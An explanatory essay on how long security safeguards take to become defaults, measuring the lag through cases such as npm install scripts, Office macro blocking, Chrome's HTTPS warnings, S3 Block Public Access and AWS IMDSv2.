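# The lag between known safeguards and their enforcement as defaults

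## What the lag is and how to measure it

In January 2016, the maintainers of npm, the JavaScript package manager, learned that install scripts (code in a package that runs automatically on installation) could spread a worm from package to package. npm stopped running these scripts by default in July 2026, ten and a half years later. npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability* records the warning, and GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) records the change.

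A safeguard is a technical measure or working practice meant to prevent or limit a known kind of harm. In computing, a safeguard is often available as an option for years before the vendor makes it the default, the setting a user gets without choosing anything. The lag is the time between when the safeguard becomes available and when it becomes the default. People harmed during the lag could have used the safeguard, but most did not know they could.

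### Six dates

Measuring a lag requires two dates, and a safeguard's history has at least six to choose from. The table lists them for an invented example, a backup program that at first stores everyone's files unencrypted.

| Date | Invented example | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk publicly described | A researcher shows that a thief with access to the server can read the backups | 2008 |
| Available as an option | The vendor adds an "encrypt my files" checkbox | 2010 |
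| Officially recommended | A national security agency advises ticking it | 2013 |
| Default for new users | New accounts start with the box ticked | 2018 |
| Enforced for existing users | The vendor ticks the box on old accounts too | 2021 |
| Old behaviour removed | The vendor deletes the code for unencrypted storage | 2024 |

This vendor's lag was five years from the official advice to the new default, or sixteen years from the researcher's demonstration to the end of unencrypted storage. The six dates give fifteen possible intervals for the same checkbox, ranging from two to sixteen years, so a press officer and a critic could each choose a different figure without lying.

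Unless someone specifies another interval, the lag is usually measured from when a safeguard becomes available as an option to when it becomes the default for new users, which is eight years in the example. Once the option exists, the vendor has done most of the engineering, and what remains is largely the decision to make it the default. However, a first version may be slow or buggy, and some of those eight years may have gone into making it suitable for everybody.

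Real histories don't always fit the table. An agency may recommend a measure before a given vendor offers it, two events may happen on the same day, and some may never happen. Even the first event can have two dates. npm heard of its problem privately in January 2016, and CERT Coordination Center's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016) made it public on 26 March. "Enforced" also needs a careful definition, because it covers two kinds of default that protect people to very different degrees. Users cannot turn off one kind at all, and can turn off the other only by a deliberate, visible step, such as clicking through a warning.

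Medical researchers often repeat that evidence takes 17 years to reach the clinic. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few they could compare. Three separate sources had arrived at 17 years, but they measured different things, so their agreement was a coincidence. One counted from original research to use in practice, another from drug discovery to sale, and the third traced chains of citations behind advances in the care of newborns. The first source had also added up results from other studies, using a single number for one that had reported a range of 6 to 13 years. With the full range, the total is 17 to 23 years.

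The choice of lag estimate can change a policy conclusion. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British cardiovascular research returns 13% a year in health gains alone if the lag is 10 years, but 6% if it is 25. They also write of optimising lags rather than always shortening them. One of their examples is lidocaine, which doctors gave widely to heart-attack patients as a preventive for 25 years without evidence that it worked, so faster adoption would not have been desirable.

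### Why the default matters

Engineers have recommended safe defaults for decades. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists "fail-safe defaults" as one of eight design principles for protecting data on shared computers, and credits the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The paper states the principle as follows: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default and lists the conditions under which it is allowed.

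Their argument depends on what happens when a designer makes a mistake, as designers of large systems will. If the system works from a list of people it lets in and the designer forgets someone, that person cannot get in and complains, so the error is found within the day. If the list is instead of people to keep out, the forgotten person gets in, everything appears to work, and the error may go unnoticed for years.

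The same asymmetry helps explain why vendors are slow to adopt a safe default late in a product's life, though the 1975 paper does not make this argument. When a vendor closes something that used to be open, every customer who relied on it notices the same week, but customers don't see the attacks that the change prevents. A default that would have disrupted almost nobody at launch disrupts many customers after they have spent ten years building on the open version.

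*SoK* (Ruohonen, 2024), a review of 148 papers on secure defaults, shows that the principle extends beyond access control to almost any setting, with risky functions off by default and protective ones on. The principle has limits. Web browsers block a list of known bad sites and allow the rest, which is the reverse of the 1975 standard, because nobody could list every legitimate website. Hospital staff sometimes have to bypass access controls to save a patient. A secure default can also become insecure over time. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

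The lag matters because users mostly keep their default settings, and the best evidence for this comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that in 1998 began enrolling new hires in its retirement plan at 3% of pay unless they opted out. Previously, employees had to sign up. When Madrian and Shea measured participation, 86% of those hired after the change were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. The earlier group had been at the company longer, but they became eligible for the plan only when the rules changed, and they still had to sign up. Employees were free to join or leave under both rules.

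That evidence comes from one company with a mild default, and people do opt out when a default costs them enough. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, by Beshears, Guo and colleagues, examined a plan that took 12% of income unless the employee objected. A year after being hired, only 25% of employees had not opted out of that rate. The effect of defaults also shrinks over time. *Smaller than We Thought?*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), followed nine American plans and found that, after accounting for job changes and withdrawals, automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. A security default that interferes with daily work probably resembles the 12% plan more than the 3% one.

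Direct evidence that people keep default settings in computing is thinner than security writers tend to assume. Ruohonen found that most of the field's claims about this lacked robust data, and in one study in the sample, owners of wireless networks often did change the factory settings. But some useful measurements exist. *Understanding User Awareness* is about encrypted DNS, which keeps the local network from seeing which sites a browser looks up.

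*Understanding User Awareness and Behaviors Concerning Encrypted DNS Settings* (2022) showed people the settings screens of several browsers and asked them to choose. On Firefox's screen, 75.6% kept the default, compared with 50% on Opera's, the only one where encryption starts switched off. Many said they assumed the default was the secure choice or didn't know what the setting did. The Opera figure probably understates how many users keep the default in practice, since the study put the screen in front of them and hardly anyone opens it otherwise.

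Interviews suggest why. In *Users' Activity Logs* (2026), a study about the records Google keeps of what its users do, most participants had left the settings alone, and one was afraid that changing them would break the email. Professionals behave similarly. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025), a study of questions that system operators post online, found that operators often assumed default security settings were secure enough, although the default encryption choices in some common server software fell short of best practice. Ruohonen's review reports that participants in a smartphone study were happy to have two-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password) if it came with registration, but would not go back and set it up later.

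### The installed base

A new default reaches new users, but existing accounts, machines and projects (the installed base) usually keep the old setting. How long the old setting lasts depends on how fast people replace them.

Take the simplest model. Each year owners replace a share *r* of the remaining old machines, and every replacement comes protected. After one year a share 1 − *r* of the machines is still unprotected, after two years (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the protected share after *t* years is

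1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

| Years after the new default | Protected, *r* = 20% | Protected, *r* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 75% |
| 3 | 49% | 88% |
| 5 | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 89% | 99.9% |

If 50% of the remaining unprotected machines gain protection each year, 95% of all machines are protected after a little over four years. At 20% a year, it takes more than thirteen. An attacker who needs only one old machine per victim cares about the last few per cent, which are the slowest to gain protection.

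Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is a real case to compare with the formula. It appeared in cars in the 1995 model year, and American rules have required it on new light vehicles since September 2011. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) reports that it was standard or optional on 80% of registered vehicles in 2023 and should reach 95% in 2034. So the lag from option to compulsory default was about sixteen years, and reaching 95% of registered vehicles should take another twenty-three because old cars stay on the road. The formula needs an *r* of about 12% for the unprotected share to fall from 20% to 5% in eleven years. The Institute's forecast is more careful because it uses a separate scrapping rate for each age of car.

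Safeguards can spread much faster or much more slowly through software than through cars. A browser that updates itself can replace nearly its whole installed base in weeks. But an online account doesn't wear out, and if nobody has a reason to replace it, *r* is zero and the formula gives zero protection forever. Only the vendor can then close the gap, by changing the setting on existing accounts.

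Growth can hide the problem. If the total number of machines rises by a share *g* each year, the unprotected share after *t* years is ((1 − *r*)/(1 + *g*))^*t*. With *r* and *g* both at 20%, 87% of machines are protected after five years, compared with 67% without growth. The number of old machines still running is the same with or without this growth. A fast-growing company can therefore report a high percentage without having protected any more of its existing customers.

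### Where the measurements go wrong

An estimate of the lag should include open cases, meaning safeguards that are still not the default, whose lag is known only to exceed the time elapsed so far. The easiest mistake is to leave them out and average only the safeguards that have become defaults. Suppose vendors introduced nine safeguards as options in 2010. Five became defaults, after 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years, and four are still off in 2026. The average of the five finished cases is 4 years. The average of all nine is at least 9.3 years, but its exact value is unknown. The median is safer here because it is 6 years, the time the fifth safeguard took, whatever happens to the other four.

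Medical researchers face the same difficulty with trials that are never published. In one Australian study in the review by Morris and colleagues, the upper end of the range from ethical approval to publication was 5.7 years for trials with positive results and infinity for those with negative or inconclusive results.

Open cases also distort comparisons between old fields and new ones. A safeguard that first appeared as an option in January 2024 cannot have a completed lag of three years by December 2026. Averaging only the finished cases will therefore make a young field such as AI agents (AI models that act through tools, for example by running commands) look quick even if its vendors are slow. Statisticians handle this by calculating, at each age, the share of safeguards still waiting that did not become defaults at that point. They multiply these shares to estimate how many safeguards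 remain optional past a given age. Each open case then counts for as long as it has been observed. The method assumes that recent cases will behave like older ones, which may well not hold in a fast-changing industry.

Leaving out open cases is one form of selection. Another is that people write histories of safeguards that mattered, often because a famous attack made them matter. Measures that vendors tried and dropped because they did not work leave little trace, but those should not count as delays anyway.

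An announcement can come before the change it describes. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) came out in June 2026 and the change itself in July, so confusing the two dates makes the measured lag wrong by a month. The July post also describes a restriction on publishing that GitHub expected around January 2027. As of December 2026 the restriction is still only planned, so its date column should stay empty. A release date also doesn't show when people started using the new default, since anyone who stays on the old version keeps the old one.

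Cars also show a gap between availability and use. In 2023 automatic emergency braking was standard or optional on 36% of registered American vehicles, but the Highway Loss Data Institute estimated that only 28% had it. The institute had to derive the second figure from the records of 13 manufacturers and use statistical modelling to fill in the rest.

Security statistics often cover only the customers of a single vendor. A company that sells cloud-security scanning can count unsafe settings only among organisations that let it scan, and those have at least one person who worries about security and a budget for it. They may be safer than average, or they may have bought the scanner because of a recent security problem. Such a figure can show a trend if the mix of customers stays steady from year to year, but it cannot show what share of all organisations remains exposed.

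## Office macros and web encryption, 1995 to 2026

In the mid-1990s, Microsoft Word ran code hidden in a stranger's document without the user's permission, and web browsers loaded most pages over unencrypted connections that outsiders could read. Microsoft began blocking such code by default in 2022, and in 2026 Google's Chrome browser began requesting the user's permission before opening an unencrypted public site. Both changes came more than 25 years after the mid-1990s, though the macro block had been available as an option for about six years and Chrome's setting for about four.

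### How a macro virus spreads

A macro is a small program stored inside an office document. Companies use macros to automate routine work, such as stopping staff from printing anything labelled confidential. Word runs some macros in response to events. For example, it runs a macro named AutoOpen when someone opens the document.

Concept, the first macro virus to spread among Word users, relied on this feature. In the trade magazine Virus Bulletin (1995), antivirus researcher Sarah Gordon explained how it worked. When someone opened an infected document, the AutoOpen macro copied the virus into Word's global template, the file on which Word bases new documents. There the virus replaced the "Save As" command with its own version, which infected every document the user saved with it.

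Concept was not designed to do damage. Its "PayLoad" macro never ran and contained only the remark "That's enough to prove my point". But Gordon pointed out that a trivial change would activate this macro, and that Word ran AutoOpen by default without alerting the user. By 6 September 1995 the general public could read about the virus in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*.

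Specialists had known of the idea of a macro virus for years. At a conference that month, Harold Highland, a veteran computing professor, said he had written one in 1989. Virus Bulletin reported that he had realised how far it could spread and stored it securely, hoping never to see one in circulation.

### Macro settings from 1995 to 2022

Official advice came quickly. In February 1996 the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, CIAC, published *Winword Macro Viruses*, which advised users to scan Word documents as they would scan programs. Starting about two weeks after infection, one of the new viruses wiped documents as users opened them. Microsoft offered a free tool that warned about any document containing macros, but users had to know about it and download it. CIAC described the automatic running of macros as "difficult to turn off" and found that one method in Word's help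 pages didn't work.

Over the next 26 years Microsoft changed the default several times.

| Version | Default treatment of an unknown macro |
|---|---|
| Word 6, in use in 1995 | Word runs it without asking |
| Word 97 | Word asks whether to enable it |
| Word 2000 and 2002 | Word runs it only if a trusted party has signed it |
| Office 2007 | Office disables it, but the user can enable it from a bar above the document |
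| Office for Windows, from 2022 | Office blocks it if the file came from the internet, and the user must unblock the file outside Office |

Word's default macro setting was stricter in 2000 than in 2007. Word 2000 already disabled unsigned macros from unknown senders, as Microsoft's *Malformed Word Document Could Enable Macro to Run Automatically* (2001) confirms. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* equates the 2007 default with the "Medium" level of Office 2003, one step below the level that allowed only signed macros. The usual complaint that Microsoft took over twenty years to block macros omits this earlier, stricter default.

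Microsoft redesigned the macro warning in Office 2007 because people ignored security questions. Older versions would not show a document until the user had answered one, and most users dismissed the warning to get on with their work, whether the file was a colleague's spreadsheet or a stranger's attachment. Office 2007 showed the document at once and left its macros off until the user chose to enable them. Attackers responded by putting instructions for enabling macros in the document, often with an arrow pointing to the button.

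A better solution was to treat files differently depending on where they came from. Windows attaches a label called Mark of the Web to files that arrive from the internet, and in March 2016 Microsoft added a setting to Office 2016 that blocks macros in files with this label. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* justified the setting by reporting that 98% of the Office threats the company's corporate email filter detected used macros. At customers' request, Microsoft added the setting to Office 2013 that October.

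The setting was off by default, and turning it on was much easier for large companies, whose administrators could apply it to every machine at once. Home users and small businesses had to edit Windows policies or the registry, a database of system settings, as Ducklin (2022) explained in *Office macro security*. Microsoft has recommended the setting to organisations in its security baseline, but the people who most needed it on by default were the least likely to read that advice.

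### The 2022 block, its pause and its restart

Microsoft announced in February 2022 that it would block macros in files from the internet by default. It began with preview users on 12 April, but withdrew the change from its main release channel in early July after complaints. Many organisations shared files through cloud storage, including Microsoft's own SharePoint and OneDrive, but hadn't marked those servers as trusted, so Office blocked macros in files from colleagues.

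Microsoft resumed the rollout on 27 July, after a few weeks' delay in which it rewrote its instructions to explain what to do with files on SharePoint or a network share. The disruption was real, but the delay and clearer instructions were enough for Microsoft to go ahead. The safeguard became the default in the main channel six years and four months after it was introduced as an option.

Users can still turn the block off, but they must open the file's properties in Windows and tick "Unblock", whereas a single click inside the document used to be enough. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, the block arrived after the headline date for businesses on the slowest update channel (January 2023) and users of Microsoft Project (August 2024). The change does not cover Office on Macs, phones or the web. If a user had approved a file before the change,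 its macros generally still run.

Commercial worries had also kept macros on. For years, security companies asked Microsoft for a version of Office without macros, or at least with macros off by default, and Microsoft always refused. Ducklin's *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* (2022) explains that reviewers and buyers judge software by what it does when first installed, so rivals could have presented Office as a product without macros. Ducklin, an antivirus veteran, is recalling Microsoft's argument and admits to simplifying it, but his account fits the pattern seen with other defaults.

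Many of the people harmed had no say in that decision. In March 1999 the Melissa virus spread through Word documents, emailing itself to the first 50 contacts of each person who opened one. The traffic overloaded mail servers and disrupted about a million email accounts, including those of people who had never opened the document.

### What attackers did next

Attackers moved away from macros quickly. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that the use of attachments with macros in malicious email campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container is a file that holds other files, such as a ZIP archive or a disk image. Windows put the Mark of the Web on the downloaded container, but the document inside could lack this mark, so Office would not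 recognise it as a file from the internet.

The count ended a month before the main rollout. Some attackers probably changed methods because of the announcements, which began in October 2021 with a plan to block an older kind of Excel macro. The figures also depend heavily on a few large criminal groups. For instance, macro use jumped in March 2022 when the group behind the Emotet malware sent more campaigns.

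Later evidence supports the same conclusion. IBM researchers found 93% less spam carrying documents with malicious macros in 2023 than a year earlier, and almost none after late March. According to Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way*, criminals who had relied on predictable methods began constantly experimenting with new ones, largely because of the block. The block took away an easy, reliable method of attack, but because both companies measured attacks rather than victims, it's unclear how many infections it prevented.

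### What an unencrypted connection exposes

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, sends everything as readable text. Anyone who controls a point along the route, such as a café's Wi-Fi router, can read the pages and passwords that pass through it. They can also alter the pages, for example by adding malicious code.

HTTPS sends the same traffic through an encrypted connection. A browser could still set up an encrypted connection to an impostor, so the site also needs a certificate. This is a file signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, to confirm that the encryption key belongs to the site.

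Netscape, which made the leading browser of the time, introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, largely to protect online payments. For many years afterwards, sites often encrypted only their login and payment pages, which left accounts exposed after login. When a user logs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every later request to show who is logged in. If those requests are unencrypted, someone on the same network can copy the cookie and use the account without knowing the password.

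In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that automated this attack. It listed people using popular sites on the same open Wi-Fi network, and its user could enter one of their accounts with a double click. The weakness was old, but exploiting it no longer took any skill. Facebook offered HTTPS for the whole visit as an option in January 2011 and made it the default for all users by the end of July 2013, a lag of two and a half years.

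Smaller sites had less money and fewer staff. The owner usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it, since browsers warn visitors away from a site whose certificate has expired. Visitors, rather than the owner, bore most of the risk of leaving a site unencrypted.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, removed most of that cost when it opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and a program on the site's server can request, install and renew them. To get a certificate, the program proves that it controls the site's name, for instance by publishing a file that Let's Encrypt specifies.

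### From "Not secure" to asking first

HTTPS use rose steeply after 2015. The table shows its share of page loads in Chrome. Google's published series starts too late to give comparable figures for the 1990s or 2010.

| Date | Step | Page loads using HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Netscape introduces HTTPS | No comparable figure |
| 2010 | Butler releases Firesheep | No comparable figure |
| 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens | 30–45% |
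| 2018 | Chrome labels all HTTP pages "Not secure" | Over 68% on Windows and Android, over 78% on Macs and ChromeOS |
| About 2020 | Growth levels off | 95–99% |
| 2025 | Google announces that Chrome will ask first | About 97% to over 99%, public sites only |

The 2018 figures come from Google's announcement of the label that February, and the others come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Free certificates and browser warnings arrived during the same few years, so the totals can't show how much each contributed.

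DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people often overlook passive warnings like this label, which appeared only after the browser had made the unsafe connection. Sometimes the label never appeared, because many sites immediately redirect HTTP requests to their HTTPS address and the unencrypted step is over before Chrome can show a warning. That step is enough for an attacker to send the user somewhere else.

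In 2022 Google added an optional setting called "Always Use Secure Connections". With it on, Chrome tries HTTPS first and, if the site doesn't support it, asks the user before continuing over HTTP. In October 2025 Google said it would turn the setting on for everyone a year later, with Chrome 154. It planned to start in April 2026 with the more than one billion people who had opted into Chrome's enhanced protection against dangerous sites.

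Google carried out the plan, releasing Chrome 154 on 22 September 2026 with the setting on by default, as the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 reported in *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). On 21 October DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed that Google had extended the protection to all users. Users can still click through the warning or switch the setting off, but both are deliberate, visible steps.

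Asking users before loading unencrypted pages would have been a poor default in 2015. With 55–70% of page loads unencrypted, Chrome would have interrupted people constantly, and they would probably have learned to dismiss the warning, as Office users had. By 2025, when Google tested the setting on a small share of users, the median user saw less than one warning a week and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Warnings were rare partly because Chrome doesn't keep warning people about unencrypted sites they visit regularly.

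The wait after 2020 is harder to justify, because the HTTPS share had almost stopped rising. But Google still had a technical problem with private addresses, such as a home router's settings page at 192.168.0.1, which accounted for many of the remaining HTTP connections. Millions of routers can use that same address, so no certificate authority can confirm who owns it. In 2024 Google introduced a version of the setting that ignores private sites, and later made that version the default. The exemption leaves some risk, but only an attacker on the same local network can exploit it.

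Some device manufacturers also had a reason to keep their public setup pages on HTTP. These pages send unencrypted messages to a device in the customer's home, and Chrome blocked those messages if the page used HTTPS. Google has since added a permission that lets an HTTPS page contact the device once the user agrees.

For many other sites, the remaining obstacle was inattention. Before changing the default, Google contacted companies responsible for large amounts of HTTP traffic. Thompson and colleagues report that for many of them, moving to HTTPS wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Many used HTTP only to redirect visitors to a secure page, and neither the visitors nor, apparently, the companies had noticed.

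## Cloud storage and server credentials, 2006 to 2026

Microsoft and Google changed their defaults by updating software on people's computers, but cloud providers rent out storage and servers that customers may set up once and leave running for years. In November 2018, Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced an option that keeps customers from publishing stored files by accident. AWS made it the default for new storage in April 2023, four years and five months later. In November 2019, AWS introduced a safer way for servers to obtain their login credentials. As of December 2026, it is still the default for only some new servers.

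### How private files became public

AWS launched its Simple Storage Service (S3) on 14 March 2006. Customers store files in online folders called buckets, and any program with the right permission can fetch the files over the internet. New buckets have always been private, but owners could open them to everyone. Many companies made buckets public on purpose, for instance to publish website pictures. Wiz's *Twenty Years of Cloud Security Research* (2026) notes that Amazon's launch announcement already mentioned giving others read access to a bucket.

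It was also easy to do by mistake. An owner could grant access through a list attached to the bucket, a list attached to a single file, or a separate policy document, and had to work out how these combined. One choice on the lists, "authenticated users", sounded like the company's own staff but meant anyone logged in to any AWS account, and anyone could open an account. *State of AWS Security* (2022), from Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring software, suggests that teams also loosen permissions after too many "access denied" errors so they can get on with their work.

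As Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975, people complain when a permission is too strict but may not notice when it is too loose. AWS also offered no log of changes to an account until 2013. Before then, according to Wiz, an owner who discovered a public S3 bucket could not tell who had made it public or when.

The public warnings also go back to March 2013, when the security company Rapid7 reported that it had found 12,328 buckets by guessing names, and that 1,951 of them, about one in six, let strangers list their contents. A series of leaks in 2017 made the problem widely known. Deep Root Analytics, a contractor for the Republican Party, left records on 198 million American voters in a public bucket. A contractor for the phone company Verizon exposed millions of customers' details, and the publisher Dow Jones exposed subscribers' details through the "authenticated users" setting.

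AWS responded that November by labelling public buckets in its console, the website where customers manage their accounts. Like Chrome's "Not secure" label, these labels helped only people who looked at them.

Block Public Access, introduced in November 2018, overrides a bucket's other permissions. Its four settings reject new public permissions and disable existing ones. Owners can apply them to a single bucket or a whole account, so that a later mistake in an access control list or policy does not expose the files. All new buckets have had the block on by default since April 2023, while older buckets kept their settings. Owners can still turn it off, but this is a deliberate, visible step, and they must then grant public access separately.

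### Did the storage default work?

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) reports that the share of S3 buckets with the full block rose from 73% to 79% between the 2023 and 2024 studies, just after the change. The share that was effectively public fell only from 1.5% to 1.48%.

The two figures are compatible. Most new buckets would have stayed private without the block, so it raises the first figure without affecting the second. The console already turned the block on for new buckets, so the 2023 change mainly extended it to buckets that customers create with scripts and other software. Some buckets are also public on purpose, and a safer default shouldn't reduce their number. Datadog excluded buckets set up as websites, but companies publish files from ordinary buckets too.

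The figures also don't compare the periods before and after the default, because Datadog published the 2023 study in November 2023, seven months after the change began. Its 2022 study found that 2% of buckets were public but used a broader definition, so the drop to 1.5% is weak evidence of the default's effect.

Even with a flat public share, the number of public buckets grew if the total did. If Datadog's customers had 20% more buckets in 2024 than in 2023, and none of the extra ones were public, the share would have fallen from 1.5% to 1.25%. Any additional public buckets may have been made public intentionally, but the percentages can't show that.

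Public access fell much more on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure's equivalent of a bucket is a storage container, which belongs to a storage account. New storage accounts have blocked public access by default since November 2023. In Datadog's studies, the share of containers that were public fell from 5% in 2023 to 2.6% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025.

The timing fits the new default, but the default alone probably can't explain the size of the fall. It applies only to new storage accounts, so new containers in old accounts don't get it, and in 2024 only 42% of containers were in accounts with the block. If the number of public containers had stayed the same, the total number of containers would have had to grow by 92% in a year to bring the public share down from 5% to 2.6%. More likely, many owners closed or deleted public containers, or the mix of customers in the sample changed. Azure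 also started with more than three times S3's public share, so it may have had more accidentally public containers for owners to close.

Datadog concludes that secure defaults are "extremely powerful" against this kind of mistake. That may be true of new storage, but a better test would compare the share of new buckets that end up public before and after the change. The default cannot do much about old buckets. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, describes the adoption of public access blocks as "plateauing" and recommends that owners turn on the block for their whole account, which also covers old buckets.

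Not every public bucket exposes sensitive data. ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively* (2025) reports that the security company Tenable found sensitive data in 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage. If that proportion held for the public S3 buckets in Datadog's 2024 sample, about one in 750 of all the buckets in the sample would be public and contain sensitive data. This estimate is rough because it combines two companies' samples. But organisations own many buckets, and an intruder needs only one exposed bucket. In 2022, when 2% of buckets were public, 36% of the organisations using S3 had at least one public bucket.

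### How a server gives away its credentials

A private bucket can still be read by an intruder who steals the credentials of a program allowed to read it. Many such programs run on virtual servers that customers rent from AWS. Developers once had to give each program a long-lived credential, meaning a password, key or token that stays valid until someone revokes it. They often pasted this credential into the program's code, where other people could find it.

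AWS's Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) removed that need. A program requests credentials from a fixed network address, 169.254.169.254, which only software on the same server can reach, and receives temporary credentials that AWS replaces frequently. The service was itself a good safeguard, but its first version answered any simple request that came from the server.

An outsider can sometimes make the server send such a request, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Suppose a website lets users import a profile picture by pasting a link, and its server fetches whatever is at that address. If a user pastes the address of the metadata service instead, and the programmer hasn't blocked it, the server may fetch its own credentials and show them to the user. The outsider can then use those credentials on another computer to do anything the program was allowed to do, such as reading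 private buckets.

Version 2 of the service, IMDSv2, adds a step. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains the design:

1. The program sends a PUT request, a type that websites seldom use, to ask for a session token.
2. The metadata service returns a secret token, which lasts up to six hours and works only on that server.
3. The program includes the token in a header, a labelled line of extra information, whenever it asks for credentials or other data.

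In the profile-picture example, the outsider controls only the address. The website always sends an ordinary GET request, so it never obtains a token, and the metadata service does not return the credentials. AWS examined real vulnerabilities and found that the two requirements together stopped the vast majority of SSRF attacks. Some attacks still work because some flaws give an outsider control over the whole request.

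Two further measures protect against badly configured network equipment. The service does not issue a token if the request has a header that proxy servers normally add when forwarding a visitor's request. It also sends the token in a packet that expires at the first device to forward it, so the token can't leave the server.

That second measure caused trouble for companies that use containers, which are isolated environments within a server, because the token may have to travel one step further to reach a program inside a container. For this reason, AWS (2022) raised the limit to two steps when it introduced a way to make version 2 the default for a machine image, the template from which a server starts.

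### Capital One and the years of warnings

Security researchers had described the weakness long before AWS fixed it. At the Black Hat conference in 2014, Andrés Riancho showed how an intruder could use a flaw in a web application to obtain the server's AWS credentials, and then use those credentials to get into the rest of the account.

In March 2019 an intruder stole server credentials from Capital One, an American bank. A misconfigured web application firewall, which is supposed to filter out malicious requests, passed the intruder's requests to the metadata service, which returned the credentials. The intruder used them to open many storage buckets and copy data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. Block Public Access would not have prevented the theft, because the buckets were already private.

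Capital One disclosed the breach in July. Senator Ron Wyden then wrote to Amazon to ask whether the intruder had used SSRF, which he called "a flaw about which experts have been warning for years" (quoted by Datadog). Amazon replied that it believed the intruder had, but attributed the breach to the firewall and to permissions that were probably broader than Capital One had intended.

AWS released IMDSv2 in November 2019, five years after Riancho's talk and four months after Capital One's disclosure. The announcement didn't mention the bank, but the first weakness it discussed was a misconfigured web application firewall. According to AWS, the vast majority of such firewalls don't pass on PUT requests, so version 2, which requires one, would probably have blocked this route into Capital One's data.

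### Was version 1 "fully secure"?

AWS left both versions of the instance metadata service on by default and recommended that customers turn version 1 off for added security. While version 1 is on, version 2 gives little protection against SSRF, because an outsider can send a version 1 request instead. The 2019 announcement nevertheless described version 1 as "fully secure", and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) repeated the phrase.

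There is a reasonable argument for letting customers keep version 1. The metadata service works as AWS designed it, giving credentials only to software on the server. In an SSRF attack, the flaw is in the customer's application or firewall, and a customer without such a flaw loses nothing by keeping version 1. AWS generally holds customers responsible for the security of what they run on its servers.

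Critics argue that applications will always have flaws, so a platform should limit the damage. Datadog describes servers that accept version 1 of AWS's instance metadata service as vulnerable to server-side request forgery (SSRF), and blames the slow adoption of version 2 on the lack of a secure default. AWS itself calls version 1 "less secure than v2" in its guidance on improving security.

The critics have the better case. AWS built version 2 because it expected customers to make these mistakes, and had studied real examples of them. "Fully secure" is a defensible description of the metadata service on its own, but customers needed to know how safe their servers were with version 1 switched on. The phrase also gave them little reason to start a tedious migration.

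Datadog notes that Azure and Google Cloud enforce comparable protections by default. Both require a fixed header on each request, which AWS considers weaker than a token because some SSRF flaws let an outsider add headers. But the header requirement protected Azure and Google customers automatically, whereas AWS customers had to find the stronger protection and turn it on.

### A default in stages

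AWS made version 2 the default, or offered it as a default, for one way of starting a server after another, rather than for all of them on a single date.

| Date | Change | New servers that accept only version 2 by default |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | AWS introduces version 2 | None |
| October 2022 | Machine images can carry the setting | Those started from an image whose owner chose it |
| March 2023 | AWS releases Amazon Linux 2023 | Those started from this operating system's images |
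| November 2023 | AWS changes the console's Quick Start menu | Those started from this menu |
| March 2024 | Customers can set a default for their account | Those in accounts and regions where the customer chose it |
| Mid-2024 (planned) | AWS changes the default for new server models | Those of models released from then on |

The lag was three years and four months for Amazon Linux and four years for the Quick Start menu, and in other cases it has not ended. A company that starts an older server model from an older image, using a script it wrote in 2018, can still get version 1 unless it has changed its account settings. Tafani-Dereeper wrote in 2025 that new servers often accepted both versions.

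These defaults are mild. When AWS (2024) introduced the account setting, it noted that customers could still override it for individual servers and that existing servers would not change. AWS has since added a stricter option that prevents new servers from starting with version 1 enabled, but customers have to turn this on too. According to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*, the option doesn't affect existing servers that already accept version 1.

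AWS had some reason to go slowly. In 2019 much software, including AWS's own older tools, supported only version 1 and would have stopped working if AWS had required version 2. AWS updated its tools, and from February 2020 it checked that new products in its marketplace supported version 2.

Large customers also had a lot of work to do. Datadog Security Labs' *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) explains that a company has to find every program that still uses version 1, work out which team owns it and update it before turning version 1 off. A company that skips this search may break an important service. AWS has counted version 1 requests on each server since 2019, but on a server running many containers the count doesn't show which container sent the requests.

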